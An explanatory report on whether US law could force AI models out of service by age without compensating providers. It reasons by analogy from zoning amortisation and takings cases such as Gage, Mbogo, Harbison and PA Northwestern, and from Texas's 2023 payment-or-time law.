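# Retiring deployed AI models by law without compensation: what US amortisation and takings cases imply

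## What amortisation without compensation is, and what retiring an AI model involves

In 1986 Hinga Mbogo opened a car repair shop on Ross Avenue in Dallas, Texas, where the zoning rules allowed one. The city later barred vehicle repair on the street without compensating Mbogo and told him to stop by April 2010. It extended the deadline in steps to August 2015, then sued to close the shop.

American lawyers call this method amortisation. A city outlaws a land use that was lawful when it began, lets it continue for a fixed time, and then ends it without compensation. Courts have mostly allowed this, as even the Institute for Justice, a law firm that represented Mbogo and campaigns against the practice, concedes. A smaller number have struck such rules down as takings of property without payment. A legislature could try the same thing with AI models by requiring those above a certain age, or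 older than a certain generation, to leave service by a set date, without compensating their owners. It is an open question whether the Constitution permits that, and for now any answer has to come by analogy from cases about things such as garages and billboards.

Mbogo's case illustrates the method well but is a weak precedent on payment. In *Mbogo v. City of Dallas* (2018), the Texas Court of Appeals upheld a trial court's dismissal of Mbogo's claims under the Texas constitution, mainly because an owner has no vested right to keep using land in a way that zoning once permitted. But Mbogo had told the court that he was not claiming a regulatory taking (defined below), so the judges did not have to decide whether there had been one. He had also bought the land in 1991, and later put about $80,000 into the building, knowing that the shop already broke the newer rules. The *Dallas City Attorney's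 Office statement regarding lawsuit against Hinga Automotive* (2016) dated the conflict to a rezoning in 2005, but the court dated it earlier, which hurt Mbogo's case because it meant that he knew about the conflict when he invested.

### The legal terms

A nonconforming use is one that was lawful when it began but breaks a rule adopted later. The Dallas code, which the Texas court quoted, protects such a use only if it complied with the rules that applied when it started and has continued regularly ever since. According to Reynolds, in *The Reasonableness of Amortization Periods for Nonconforming Uses*, early zoning laws generally left such uses alone, partly because courts saw constitutional problems with removing them and partly because people expected them to disappear. An owner could repair the building but usually could not expand the business, and lost the right to continue the use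 by abandoning it. Many of the uses survived anyway, so cities began setting deadlines for ending them.

The amortisation period is the time between the new rule and the deadline for ending the use. Its stated purpose is to give the owner a chance to earn back money already invested.

The word comes from accounting. A company that amortises an asset spreads its cost over several years and charges part of it against income each year. The company can keep using the asset, which may go on earning long after its book value reaches zero. In zoning, the word refers to a legal deadline for ending a use, which may or may not match what the owner has earned. A few ordinances have linked the two. The American Society of Planning Officials' *Elimination of Non-Conforming Uses* (1949) describes a rule in Fernandina, Florida, that gave an owner one year for each $1,000 of value in the building and stock.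 Most of the ordinances in the same survey simply fixed a date or a number of years. Critics think the accounting term makes the practice sound better than it is. The sponsor of a Texas bill called amortisation an "accounting maneuver" that lets owners "compensate themselves", in a statement reproduced in the Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2023). Under the resulting law, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 929* (2023), an owner whom a Texas city orders to stop has been able since May 2023 to choose between payment and carrying on until the business has earned back the loss, so a city could no longer do to a shop like Mbogo's what Dallas did.

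If a company writes off the cost of training a model over three years, that is some evidence of how long it expected the model to earn money. A legislature might reasonably consider that figure when deciding how long to wait before a model must be retired, but nothing in the zoning cases makes it binding.

Cities impose amortisation under the police power, a state's general power to regulate for health, safety, morals and welfare. States commonly delegate this power to their cities. The federal government has no such general power and must rely on the powers that the Constitution lists, so a national law on AI models would have to rest on at least one of those.

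Eminent domain is the power to take private property for public use on payment of just compensation. A city that wanted to remove a garage could always condemn it and pay the owner. The planning officials' 1949 report noted that early zoning authorities did use eminent domain against nonconforming uses, and that Massachusetts had authorised cities in 1941 to buy out structures that broke the height rules around public airports. But the report objected that clearing every nonconforming use this way "would be very costly". Amortisation achieves much the same result without compensation, though the city has to wait.

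The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment limits that bargain: "nor shall private property be taken for public use, without just compensation." The clause at first bound only the federal government. The Supreme Court extended it to the states in 1897 through the Fourteenth Amendment, according to FindLaw's *The Fifth Amendment's "Takings" Clause*, so it now constrains Congress, state legislatures and city councils.

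A regulatory taking is a regulation that burdens property so heavily that the Constitution requires payment, even though the government seizes nothing and the owner keeps the title. It is harder to spot than a taking in which the government condemns a house to widen a road, an example from the Heritage Foundation's *The Takings Clause*. The idea goes back to *Pennsylvania Coal v. Mahon* (1922), which said that government may regulate property to a certain extent, but that a regulation that "goes too far" counts as a taking (reprinted in Oregon State University's *The Takings Clause*). Courts now judge most such claims by the three-factor *Penn Central* test, with a stricter total-loss rule for land that has lost all economic use.

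Owners who resist amortisation therefore usually argue that a deadline imposed under the police power is really eminent domain without compensation. AI providers would presumably make the same argument against a retirement schedule.

### What a deployed model consists of, and what retirement changes

The core of a deployed AI model is its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A large model has many billions of them. They are stored as files and do nothing until someone loads them onto servers with suitable chips. Customers then need a way to reach the model, usually an application programming interface (API). Their software sends a request that names a model, and the servers run the calculation and return an answer.

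A provider develops a model and offers it to others, under contracts with its customers and often with cloud companies that sell access to the model on their own platforms. A deployer is a business or public body that builds a provider's model into its own product or work, such as a hospital's note-taking system or a bank's help desk. It may have spent months writing instructions for one particular model and testing the results.

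In this report, retiring a model means ending customers' access to it. Providers already do this by choice. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* classes Claude models as active, legacy, deprecated or retired. A deprecated model still works but has a retirement date and a recommended replacement. Requests to a retired model fail, and on Anthropic's own API they return a 404 ("not found") error.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a recent example. Anthropic gave notice on 30 September 2026 and retired the model on 30 November, just over the 60-day minimum it promises for publicly released models. Deployers had that time to find where their software used the model, test a replacement and change the code.

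A provider can keep a model's weights after retiring it. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of retired models for the long term, and hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. Retirement can therefore be reversed, unlike demolition. A provider that keeps the weights could also, in principle, go on running the model in-house. Whether a retirement law should allow that depends on the danger it addresses. Ending public access may be enough if the danger is what outsiders do with an old model, but it would not reduce the risk of someone stealing the stored weights.

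A model can also be retired on one platform while still running on another. Anthropic's retirement dates cover the services it operates, while Amazon and Google set their own schedules for the same models on Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Google Cloud's service. A legal retirement schedule would therefore have to name every company that must stop serving the model, because an order addressed only to the developer could leave it running on other platforms.

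### Hosted, open-weight and embedded models

How much a withdrawal order could achieve depends on where the copies are.

A closing date for a model is most like a closing date for a shop when the model is hosted, meaning that it runs on servers the provider controls or contracts for. A handful of companies hold the weights, and they can cut off every customer by closing the access point. Enforcement looks fairly simple because an inspector can send a request and see whether it fails.

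An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. The government could order the developer to take down the files and order commercial hosts within its jurisdiction to stop serving them, but it could not recall copies already downloaded. A user with a private copy and enough hardware could keep running the model after the deadline, and so could anyone abroad. A legislature could outlaw continued use, but it would then be regulating a very large number of users, most of whom it could not identify.

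An embedded model runs inside a device or installed software, for example in a car or a medical scanner. If the device connects to the internet, the manufacturer may be able to disable or replace the model with an update. Otherwise, someone needs physical access to the device. Withdrawing an embedded model also burdens a different person, the buyer, who owns the device and has paid for it to work. A product that calls a hosted model over the internet may look identical to the user, but its maker has to connect it to a different model or it will stop working when the hosted model is shut down.

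Congress has so far written mainly with hosted models in mind. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, which Representative Ted Lieu introduced on 23 July, applies to large companies that make a system available "through a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism". What counts as an "other similar mechanism" is unclear. The bill would have the Secretary of Homeland Security revise its coverage every year, taking into account how developers make their weights available, so it could later cover open-weight models.

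### Four kinds of order that take a model out of service

Governments might force a model offline for quite different reasons, and the zoning cases bear on only one of them.

Emergency shutdown is a response to an incident. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, the Secretary could order a company to cut off access to a system, or shut it down, after a "covered incident". Covered incidents include unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage, and interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down. The company would have to preserve the weights and could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The model's age would not matter. The bill also lists measures for the Secretary to consider, including moving an operation that depends on a troubled system to an earlier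 version of it, a fallback that a law retiring models by age might remove.

A defect recall is based on a finding that something is wrong with a product. The maker has to repair, replace or withdraw it, and a corrected version can usually go back on sale. For AI, that might mean withdrawing a version with a security flaw and releasing a patched one.

Deletion as a penalty is a response to wrongdoing. If a company trained a model on data it had no right to use, a regulator or court might order it to destroy the model so that it does not profit from the violation. The company would have to delete the weights themselves, and its objection that it had not yet recovered its investment would count for little.

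Scheduled retirement needs no incident, defect or wrongdoing. The model was lawful when it was released and may be working as its developer intended, but a later rule sets a date by which it must leave service. Amortisation is the natural precedent because the nonconforming garage was in the same position. The Los Angeles ordinance in the planning officials' 1949 report required owners to remove or convert commercial and industrial buildings in residential zones once the buildings reached 20, 30 or 40 years of age, depending on the type of construction. The city counted from the date of construction, but no owner had to comply until 20 years after the ordinance took effect. A retirement schedule could likewise count from a model's release and add a minimum period after enactment.

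Zoning differs from a nationwide retirement order in at least one large way, which is that it ends a use only in a particular place. Mbogo could repair cars elsewhere, and by 2016, according to an opponent at the hearing, he already had a new location with his sign up. The land on Ross Avenue also kept its value for other purposes. A hosted model under a nationwide order would have nowhere in the country to move to, and old weights have much less obvious alternative uses. Courts have approved deadlines for shops and signs in a setting where owners could move, so their rulings may not carry over to an order that rules out moving.

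### Whether any US law or bill sets such dates

No US law or bill appears to set withdrawal dates for AI models by age or generation. The best single source for checking this is Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's list of active bills in Congress, current to 3 August 2026. Its section on restrictions for developers and deployers covers more than three dozen bills, on subjects from chatbots for children to chip exports, and none of the summaries describes a retirement schedule. Besides the AI Kill Switch Act, the closest bill is the FRONTIER Act, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model on a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk.

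Two later proposals, as reported, would restrict AI models based on their safety or capability, not on how long they have been in service. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported on a draft from Senate negotiators in mid-September that would give the government power to block unsafe models. Later that month, Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, described a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a federal department to police the industry.

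The negative result is limited because Steptoe covers only a selection of bills and does not track state legislatures, which hold the police power and could act first.

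## How amortisation works in zoning and why most courts have allowed it

There is no AI retirement law to examine, so the precedents have to come from zoning. The ordinances courts have reviewed differ in detail but follow much the same sequence, starting with a new rule and ending with an order to close.

### From new rule to closing order

A city needs authority from its state before it can end an existing use. *The Elimination of Nonconforming Signs* (Beal, 1966), a report for city planners, described a 1963 review of state zoning laws. Most of the laws gave cities a general power to zone and did not mention removing existing uses, while some prohibited removal. Where the law did not mention removal, courts in several states treated amortisation as part of the general power to zone.

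The city council then changes the zoning map or the list of permitted uses. The Winston-Salem ordinance in *State v. Joyner* (Supreme Court of North Carolina, 1975) divided the city into thirteen types of district and listed the permitted uses over eleven and a half pages. It allowed building-salvage yards in one type of district and banned them in the type where Roy Joyner had opened a yard in 1966.

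Some laws require owners to register existing uses, which gives officials a list of what was there before the ban and makes it harder for a latecomer to claim the grace period. New York allowed existing billboards in the Catskill Park to stay until 1 January 1976, but only if someone registered them with the state by 1 January 1972, according to the statute published by the New York State Senate. That law led to the New York Court of Appeals' *Modjeska Sign v. Berle* (1977), a dispute over 96 signs. Annual licences can provide a similar record. In the New York Court of Appeals' *Matter of Harbison v. City of Buffalo* (1958), the city had licensed Andrew Harbison's barrel yard every year from 1936 before it ordered the yard to close.

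The usual limits on expansion apply while the use continues, and some cities go further. Stockton, California, for example, banned structural alterations to nonconforming signs during their last five years.

Local governments set amortisation deadlines in different ways. In *City of Los Angeles v. Gage* (1954), probably the most influential amortisation case, the city counted five years from 1 June 1946 or from the day a use became nonconforming, whichever was later. Monterey County, California, gave billboard owners one year from the date it rezoned the land, a deadline they challenged in *National Advertising Co. v. County of Monterey* (1970). Tallahassee, Florida, set a fixed date, telling petrol stations around the State Capitol in January 1939 to close by 1 January 1949. The last one open took its case to a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, in *Standard Oil Co. v. City of Tallahassee*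 (1950).

When Beal surveyed local planning agencies in the 1960s, 117 of the 366 that replied required owners to remove at least some lawful signs. The deadlines ranged from three months to 15 years, and three and five years were the most common. The agencies subscribed to an advisory service and chose whether to answer, so the share among all local governments may have been lower.

Officials can sometimes change the deadline for an individual owner. Los Angeles had granted several thousand variances (permissions to depart from a zoning rule) and exceptions before 1946, and those without a time limit could continue indefinitely. Officials can also shorten the period. In *Livingston Rock etc. Co. v. County of L. A.* (1954), the county allowed a concrete-mixing plant to stay for 20 years, but its planning commission could revoke that permission after a public hearing if the plant endangered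 health or safety or became a nuisance. The commission revoked it less than nine months after the rezoning and ordered the plant to close by the end of January 1952.

Once the closing date passes, the use is unlawful and the city can ask a court for an injunction ordering it to stop. Los Angeles did this against Gage. Buffalo refused to renew Harbison's licence, and Winston-Salem sent Joyner several notices between 1971 and 1973 before prosecuting him. New Orleans took no civil action against a corner grocery that had missed its deadline, so the owner of a nearby property sued and won in the Supreme Court of Louisiana (*State Ex Rel. Dema Realty Co. v. McDonald*, 1929).

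Rules like these still exist. The New York City zoning text published by NYC Planning, last amended in June 2024, allows certain uses of lightly built land in residential districts to continue for three years after 15 December 1961, or after the date they became nonconforming if that is later.

### Why cities stopped waiting

Nonconforming uses lasted longer than early planners had expected, partly because zoning protected them from new competitors nearby. A shop in a new residential district might be the only one its neighbours could walk to. The court in *Gage* quoted a planner, Bartholomew, who complained that such uses "send down deeper roots".

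Cities could buy out nonconforming uses, but this was costly. They could also use nuisance law, but it applies to businesses that cause real harm, and many nonconforming uses were only out of place. Owens (1991) presents amortisation as a middle course between leaving old uses alone and ending them immediately, and points to unfairness among businesses, since a new shop that must obey a strict sign rule competes with older shops that still have large signs.

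### The plumbing yard on Cochran Avenue

Gage bought two adjoining lots on Cochran Avenue in Los Angeles in 1930, when the zoning allowed commerce there. He built a two-family house on one lot and rented out the upper half. He lived in the lower half and ran a plumbing-supply business from one of its rooms, keeping stock in the garage and in open racks and bins on the other lot. In 1946 the city rezoned the street for housing and gave businesses like his five years to leave. The city sued Gage when he stayed.

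The trial court ruled for Gage. It found that the yard was neither noisy nor unsightly, that it did not reduce the value of neighbouring property, and that Gage could not move without substantial loss. It concluded that he had a vested right to continue. The California Court of Appeal reversed. Because the two sides had agreed most of the facts in writing, including that the yard made more noise than a purely residential street would have, the appeal judges considered themselves free to set aside the trial court's conclusions. They presumed that the ordinance was valid and required Gage to show otherwise.

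On the agreed figures, the loss looked small. A new site would cost about $10,000 and the lot he was leaving was worth $7,500, so he would pay a net $2,500 for land. Moving the stock and building new racks would cost about another $2,500, for a total of $5,000. The business took in between $125,000 and $350,000 a year, so the known costs were roughly 0.3 to 0.8 per cent of five years' revenue.

That comparison favours the city, because Gage had to pay for the move out of profit. The opinion gives no profit figure. If his profit was 5 per cent of revenue, $5,000 would have been about 6 per cent of five years' profit at the top of the revenue range and 16 per cent at the bottom. The $5,000 also left out the cost of advertising the new address and any customers he lost, which the parties could not estimate. But the business would probably have survived even if the move had taken 16 per cent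 of its profit.

Other facts helped the city. Gage could find suitably zoned land within half a mile, the house could still be used as a home, and he could build another on the open lot. By the time of the decision, he had had eight years to move. In *Jones v. City of Los Angeles* (1930), the state's highest court had refused to let the city close existing sanatoriums without a grace period. The *Gage* court distinguished that case partly because the sanatorium owners had invested heavily in special buildings that they could not immediately use for anything else. The judges did not rule on the ordinance's much longer deadlines for nonconforming buildings.

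### Whether ending a use differs only in degree

In the most influential part of *Gage*, the court rejected the objection that closing an established business differs in kind from zoning vacant land. It called the difference "merely one of degree".

The court started from restrictions that courts already accepted. A city may zone vacant land even if its value drops sharply. In *Euclid v. Ambler* (1926), the Supreme Court upheld zoning that cut land from $10,000 to $2,500 an acre. A city may also stop an owner from extending a nonconforming building, replacing it or reopening it after a long closure. These rules all cost existing owners money. A deadline for ending the use costs them more, but the court considered this the same kind of loss and asked whether the public gained enough to justify it. A grace period makes that easier to show, because the owner can make plans, keep trading and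 enjoy a local monopoly for as long as the business stays.

A grace period reduces the owner's loss but does not eliminate it. For example, if a business cannot move and would otherwise earn $1,000 a year for 20 years, those earnings are worth about $9,800 today at a discount rate of 8 per cent. If the city closes the business at once, the owner loses all of that. With five years' grace the loss falls to about $5,800, and with ten years to about $3,100.

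Critics reply that the amount does not matter if the city is taking property. In *Joyner*, the city did not dispute that closing the yard immediately would have required compensation. Justice Lake, dissenting, thought that waiting three years changed nothing, and compared it to sparing a dog pain by cutting off its tail an inch at a time. Judge Van Voorhis, dissenting in *Harbison*, ridiculed the idea that a city may take property without payment "provided that it does not take too much", and asked why the city should not pay if the sum is really so small.

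The court's argument is weakest where it moves from future uses to existing ones. Forcing an owner to close a shop takes away a business that a ban on extending it would leave in place. The Supreme Court of Louisiana had not addressed this difference in 1929. It reasoned that if a village could keep shops out of a residential district, it "follows necessarily" that the village could remove those already there, although it acknowledged that the US Supreme Court had not faced that question in *Euclid*.

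But as the lead opinion in *Harbison* observed, a rule that protects every existing use would give the owner of a car park or a tennis court a permanent right to keep it there once the city adopted its ordinance, however much the neighbourhood changed later. The argument from degree is most convincing on facts like Gage's, where the owner lost a location but kept the business, and much less convincing when the business has to close altogether.

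The court counted Gage's monopoly during the grace period as partial compensation, since he could expect no new competitor on his street. This part of the argument would probably not carry over to AI. A law that retired models by age would leave an old model competing with newer ones until it was retired, so its provider would not get a monopoly.

### Seven other decisions

By 1975 most courts that had considered amortisation held it valid if the period was reasonable, according to the Supreme Court of North Carolina, which adopted the same rule. Courts in Ohio and Missouri, among others, had rejected it. Three of the seven favourable decisions below did not settle whether the particular owner had to close, leaving that to another proceeding.

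| Decision | Use | Time allowed | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court of Louisiana, *Dema Realty* (1929) | Corner grocery | 1 year | Court approved the closure | The shopkeepers offered no evidence that a year was too short |
| Fifth Circuit, *Standard Oil* (1950) | Petrol station opposite the State Capitol | Nearly 10 years | Court approved the closure, 2–1 | The company's loss did not outweigh the city's interest in the area around public buildings |
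| California Supreme Court, *Livingston Rock* (1954) | Concrete-mixing plant | 20 years, or less after a hearing | Court approved the ordinance, 4–3, but not this early closure | Owners had a long exception and could lose it only through a hearing |
| New York Court of Appeals, *Harbison* (1958) | Barrel-reconditioning yard | 3 years | Court ordered a trial, 4–3 | The lower courts had not asked whether three years was reasonable |
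| California Supreme Court, *National Advertising* (1970) | 42 billboards | 1 year | 31 had to go and 11 could stay longer, 4–3 | The company had written off the cost of the 31 but not of the 11 |
| Supreme Court of North Carolina, *Joyner* (1975) | Building-salvage yard | 3 years | Court approved the closure | Joyner had at most a three-year lease and could sell his stock in that time |
| New York Court of Appeals, *Modjeska* (1977) | 96 billboards | 6½ years | Court ordered a hearing | No court had examined whether the period was fair to this company |

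Later courts have made the Tallahassee decision look harsher than it was. The city set the January 1949 deadline in January 1939, less than three months after the station opened, and the 1948 ordinance repeated it. But the judges in *Gage* described a grace period from April 1948 to January 1949, and the Supreme Court of North Carolina listed the case among those with one-year limits.

The company's loss was nonetheless severe. In *Standard Oil Co. v. City of Tallahassee, Fla.* (1949), the trial judge in the United States District Court for the Northern District of Florida accepted that the property was worth about $55,000 as a petrol station and no more than $5,000 as bare land for housing, because the improvements had no other use. He also refused to hear testimony on safety, since the city could not show that the junction was more dangerous than those at other stations. The closure therefore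 rested on the general welfare, in particular the city's wish to improve a run-down area around the Capitol. This makes the case unusually strong support for closing a business at great cost to its owner. But neither court worked out how much of its investment the company had earned back during the ten years.

*Livingston Rock* is weaker support than its result suggests. The owners had spent $18,000 on the plant and $80,000 on lorries shortly before the county rezoned the area, and they got less than a week's notice of the revocation hearing. The majority did not have the transcript of that hearing and left the owners to challenge the revocation in a different kind of proceeding. Justice Carter objected in dissent that an exception the county could take away at any time did not count as an exception.

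The majority in *Harbison* was also divided on its reasoning. Only one judge joined the lead opinion in full. Two others agreed with the result because of an earlier New York case that generally protected existing uses but allowed a city to end one if the owner's loss was slight. Four years later, in *Town of Hempstead v. Romano* (1962), a New York trial court noted the limited support for the opinion and added that it had not established how far a city could go in ending existing uses.

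In *Joyner*, the Supreme Court of North Carolina expressly declined to say whether a three-year amortisation period would have been reasonable if Joyner had owned the land instead of renting it.

### What makes a period reasonable

None of these courts adopted a formula for the right number of years. They did look at many of the same facts.

Courts look most closely at the owner's investment. In *Modjeska* the New York Court of Appeals held that the amortisation period should be longer for larger investments. It told the trial court to consider how much the company had originally spent on its signs, how much it had earned back, how long the signs were likely to last, and whether the company was bound by leases on the sites or could end them early.

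Courts have little sympathy for owners who spend money after learning of the deadline. Joyner signed a lease running to 1979 after the Winston-Salem ordinance took effect, and kept improving the yard. In Monterey, the sign company made 25 advertising contracts after the rezoning, and the majority in *National Advertising* held that it did so "at its own peril" where a contract covered a sign it had already written off.

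Remaining life is a related factor, since an old structure has had longer to pay for itself. In *Rochester Poster Advertising Co. v. Town of Brighton*, a New York court considered a 34-month period for a billboard that had stood for 52 years. The Monterey signs dated from 1933 to 1950, and the company argued that repairs had added many years to their useful life. The majority replied that an owner could not use repairs to defeat a law meant to phase the signs out.

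Justice Sullivan, dissenting in *National Advertising*, thought that this confused tax accounting with economic value. A fully written-off asset may still earn money, and he calculated that 39 of the signs together earned about $3,630 a year in net income. He doubted that people would accept the majority's approach so calmly if a city applied it to "an elegant though elderly apartment house". His objection seems right as economics. A tax schedule shows when the owner has deducted the cost, which is useful evidence that the owner has recovered it, but it does not measure what the owner will lose by closing.

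Courts also ask whether the owner can move. Gage could move to a site half a mile away. In *Harbison*, the New York Court of Appeals wanted evidence on the nearest place the barrel business could go, the cost of moving, and whether it could stay if it stopped storing barrels outside. Courts also consider what the land is worth without the use. In *Modjeska*, the New York Court of Appeals noted that a ban on billboards left the landowner free to use the land in other ways, and reasoned that a company renting space for a sign could not have greater rights than its landlord. But a use can be ended even if its building cannot be reused, as happened to Standard Oil in Tallahassee.

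Harm to the neighbours matters, but a city does not have to prove that the business is a nuisance in the ordinary sense. The Supreme Court of Louisiana used circular reasoning to call the grocery a nuisance, holding that any business run in violation of a zoning ordinance was a public nuisance. It also had evidence that the grocery reduced the value of the neighbour's property by $2,000. In *Gage*, the appeal judges relied less on harm from the plumbing yard itself than on the benefit of keeping the whole district residential.

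The reason for a ban affects how quickly a government can enforce it. In *Modjeska*, the New York Court of Appeals said that a state may immediately remove a billboard that endangers drivers, but that requiring immediate removal for the sake of appearance alone would have been unreasonable.

The length of the period means little without these other facts. One year was enough for a small grocery but too short for eleven of the signs in Monterey, and the New York judges thought even six and a half years might be too short for Modjeska's signs. Van Voorhis complained in his *Harbison* dissent that the periods courts had approved bore "no discoverable relation" to the businesses.

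The burden of proof probably explains part of this unevenness. Because courts presume that an ordinance is valid, an owner who brings poor evidence tends to lose. The New Orleans shopkeepers gave the court no evidence of the size of their business. The company in *National Advertising* put a book value on every sign equal to 40 per cent of its original cost, regardless of age. It offered only its own assertion as support, and the majority gave the figure no weight. An owner with detailed accounts might do considerably better against the same deadline.

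### How much of the investment the owner must recover

Despite the name "amortisation", courts have generally not required that owners recover their whole investment before they have to stop the use. In *Modjeska*, the New York Court of Appeals said that the period may be too short for an owner to recoup the whole investment, but not so short that it causes a substantial loss. If the owner shows that the loss outweighs the public benefit, the period is unreasonable. The New York Court of Appeals (1983) later applied the same criteria to other billboards and found the period long enough.

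The judges in *Gage* expected the grace period "at least partially to offset" the owner's loss. Beal likewise told planners that the aim was to let owners recover some, but not necessarily all, of their investment. In his view, the grace period was not meant to replace future profit, even if a sign was still earning money on the day its owner had to take it down.

*National Advertising* comes closest to requiring full recoupment. The majority let the company keep its eleven newer signs until it had recovered their original cost. Under the company's tax depreciation schedule, nine of them had about two or three years left when the court ruled in January 1970, and the other two had about five and six. The company had already written off the cost of the 31 older signs under the same schedule, so the one-year deadline stood for those.

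This approach protects recent investors well but offers hardly any protection to those who invested long ago. Sullivan saw no limit to it, writing that if a city could remove any fully written-off structure after a year, it could presumably do so after six months or one month.

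## Where courts and legislatures have refused amortisation without payment

A minority of state courts reject amortisation no matter how long the owner has to wind down. Other courts accept amortisation but refuse to enforce a deadline that is too short given the owner's investment. Legislatures have also intervened, mostly to require payment where the courts had not.

### State courts that reject the method

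The clearest rejection came from Pennsylvania, in a dispute over an adult bookshop. PA Northwestern Distributors opened the shop in rented premises in Moon Township on 4 May 1985, with all the permits it needed. Four days later the township announced plans to regulate such businesses, and its ordinance took effect on 28 May. The ordinance barred adult businesses within 500 feet of schools, churches and some other places, and within 1,000 feet of residential zones. It gave existing businesses 90 days to comply. The shop was too close to a school, a church and a residential district, so it would have had to close or move less than four months after opening.

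The township won in the lower courts. The Commonwealth Court, a state appeal court, relied on its own decision in *Sullivan v. Zoning Board of Adjustment* (1984), which had adopted the argument from degree in *Gage*.

In *PA Northwestern Distributors, Inc. v. Zoning Hearing Board* (1991), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania reversed. Justice Larsen wrote for the majority that a lawful nonconforming use is a vested property right. A government can end the use if it is a nuisance or the owner has abandoned it, but otherwise must use eminent domain and pay. Amortisation was therefore "per se confiscatory", however long the grace period. The majority relied on Pennsylvania's constitution, so the rule binds only that state and does not depend on how federal courts read the Takings Clause.

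The township argued that the shop could move to a permitted site or sell something else. In *Gage*, the fact that the business could move had counted heavily in the city's favour. The Pennsylvania majority thought this irrelevant, because the state constitution protects an owner's right to use property in any lawful way the owner chooses. The majority also worried that amortisation would discourage investment, and that a city could one day use it to make a family leave its home. The worry about homes is less persuasive than it sounds, because a court that weighed the public benefit against the owner's loss would presumably find very little benefit in evicting a family from a lawful house.

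All seven justices agreed that the ordinance was invalid, but only four supported the absolute rule. Chief Justice Nix, joined by Justice Papadakos, would have allowed reasonable amortisation. He objected to this ordinance because 90 days was too short for a merchant to get out of contracts, find another income or earn a reasonable return. Justice McDermott also thought the period was too short and that a longer one might be lawful. If one member of the majority had joined them, Pennsylvania would have a rule much like California's. The decision still appears to be good law.

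The Pennsylvania majority drew on an older Missouri case, *Hoffmann v. Kinealy* (Stone, 1965). Two people owned adjoining lots in St. Louis where lumber had been stored in the open since 1910, according to CaseBriefsCo's *Hoffmann v. Kinealy*, a summary for law students. A 1950 amendment to the zoning ordinance required such uses to end within six years. The Supreme Court of Missouri held that this was a taking, and ridiculed the idea that a city need not pay "if the property was not too valuable and the taking was not too soon". Six years was ample time to move the lumber, so an unusually harsh deadline does not explain the result.

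Missouri courts have continued to rely on *Hoffmann*. In a later billboard case, *Odegard Outdoor Advertising, LLC v. Board of Zoning Adjustment*, the court cited it for the rule that a zoning authority must either let an existing use continue or compensate the owner. The scope of the rule is less clear. A Missouri court declined to decide how *Hoffmann* fits with *University City v. Diveley Auto Body* (1967), a later decision by the state's supreme court.

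Indiana once also refused amortisation without payment. Miller (1982), in *Ailes v. Decatur County Area Planning Commission*, described two county ordinances that ended existing uses after a set number of years, and local residents who were under injunctions against running junkyards at their homes. The Indiana Supreme Court sided with the residents in 1983. The same court appears to have overruled *Ailes* in *Board of Zoning Appeals v. Leisz* (1998), so it is no longer safe to rely on. Purdue Extension, an Indiana university's outreach service, lists compulsory termination after a specified time among the restrictions that a local ordinance might include.

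Ohio's leading case still seems to be *City of Akron v. Chapman* (1953), in which the state's supreme court protected a junkyard from a similar order. Larsen cited a later Ohio appeals court decision, *Sun Oil Co. v. City of Upper Arlington* (1977), as agreeing with the Missouri view.

### Deadlines too short for the investment

In *City of La Mesa v. Tweed and Gambrell* (1956), a California appeal court accepted amortisation in principle but refused to let La Mesa close a planing mill (a workshop that smooths and shapes timber) after five years. The mill's building had about 20 years of useful life left. Two years earlier, the court in *Gage* had approved the same period for the plumbing yard. The results differed because Gage had no specialised building to give up.

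An owner who proves that an amortisation period was too short usually gets more time, not money, as the sign company in *National Advertising* did for its newer billboards. The city can also correct the ordinance by adopting a longer period. In Pennsylvania a longer period would not help, and the city would have to buy out a lawful business to close it.

### Laws that require payment

Some early laws requiring payment covered billboards. Under the Highway Beautification Act of 1965, a state that fails to control signs along interstates and other major highways risks losing part of its federal highway money. The act requires compensation when the state removes a sign that was lawful when it went up, and the federal government bears most of the cost. For some years cities avoided this requirement by amortising signs under their own zoning laws. In 1978 Congress amended the act to require payment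 for signs along those highways even when cities remove them under zoning laws. California has since adopted its own payment rule for billboards, with exceptions.

These laws do not show that the Constitution requires payment, because a legislature can require it even when the Constitution does not. Billboard owners also had an organised industry to argue for them.

The Texas law of 2023 is much broader than the billboard laws because it covers almost any use that a city orders to stop for breaking its zoning rules. The sponsor's statement, reproduced by the Texas Senate Research Center, described a roofing-materials factory with 150 workers that had operated for 80 years. Under threat of amortisation, the company agreed to leave within seven years. The statement did not name the factory, but the description appears to fit the GAF shingle plant in West Dallas. The sponsor also said that officials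 in another city cleared out several car businesses to create an "arts-gateway" and sought fines of $1,000 a day from those that stayed.

The Texas Legislature set out a detailed procedure. Before a hearing on a zoning change that would make existing uses nonconforming, the city must write to every affected owner and occupant at least ten days ahead. The letter has to warn them, in bold capitals, that they may lose the right to continue using their property as they do now. If the city then orders a use to stop, it must tell the owner or tenant about two remedies, and they have 30 days to choose between them:

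- **Payment.** The city pays the direct costs of stopping, such as demolition, moving, ending a lease and paying off a mortgage, plus the fall in the property's market value. The use must end within ten days of payment.
- **Time.** The owner or tenant carries on until the business has earned that same amount under generally accepted accounting principles, and then has to stop immediately.

If the owner and the tenant disagree, the owner's choice prevails. If neither replies in time, the city chooses.

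Payment is usually worth more to the owner than time. Suppose a business earns $80,000 profit a year on land worth $800,000 with the business allowed and $400,000 without it. Ignoring moving costs, the city would owe $400,000, or the owner could stay for five years and earn that sum. Payment fully compensates the owner, whereas staying only lets the owner collect five years of profit that would have come in anyway before losing $400,000 in land value. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, that later loss is worth about $248,000 today. Owners who understand this will mostly ask for payment, unless they have other reasons to stay. A business that makes no profit might prefer time, because it could stay until it had earned back the loss, which could take a very long time.

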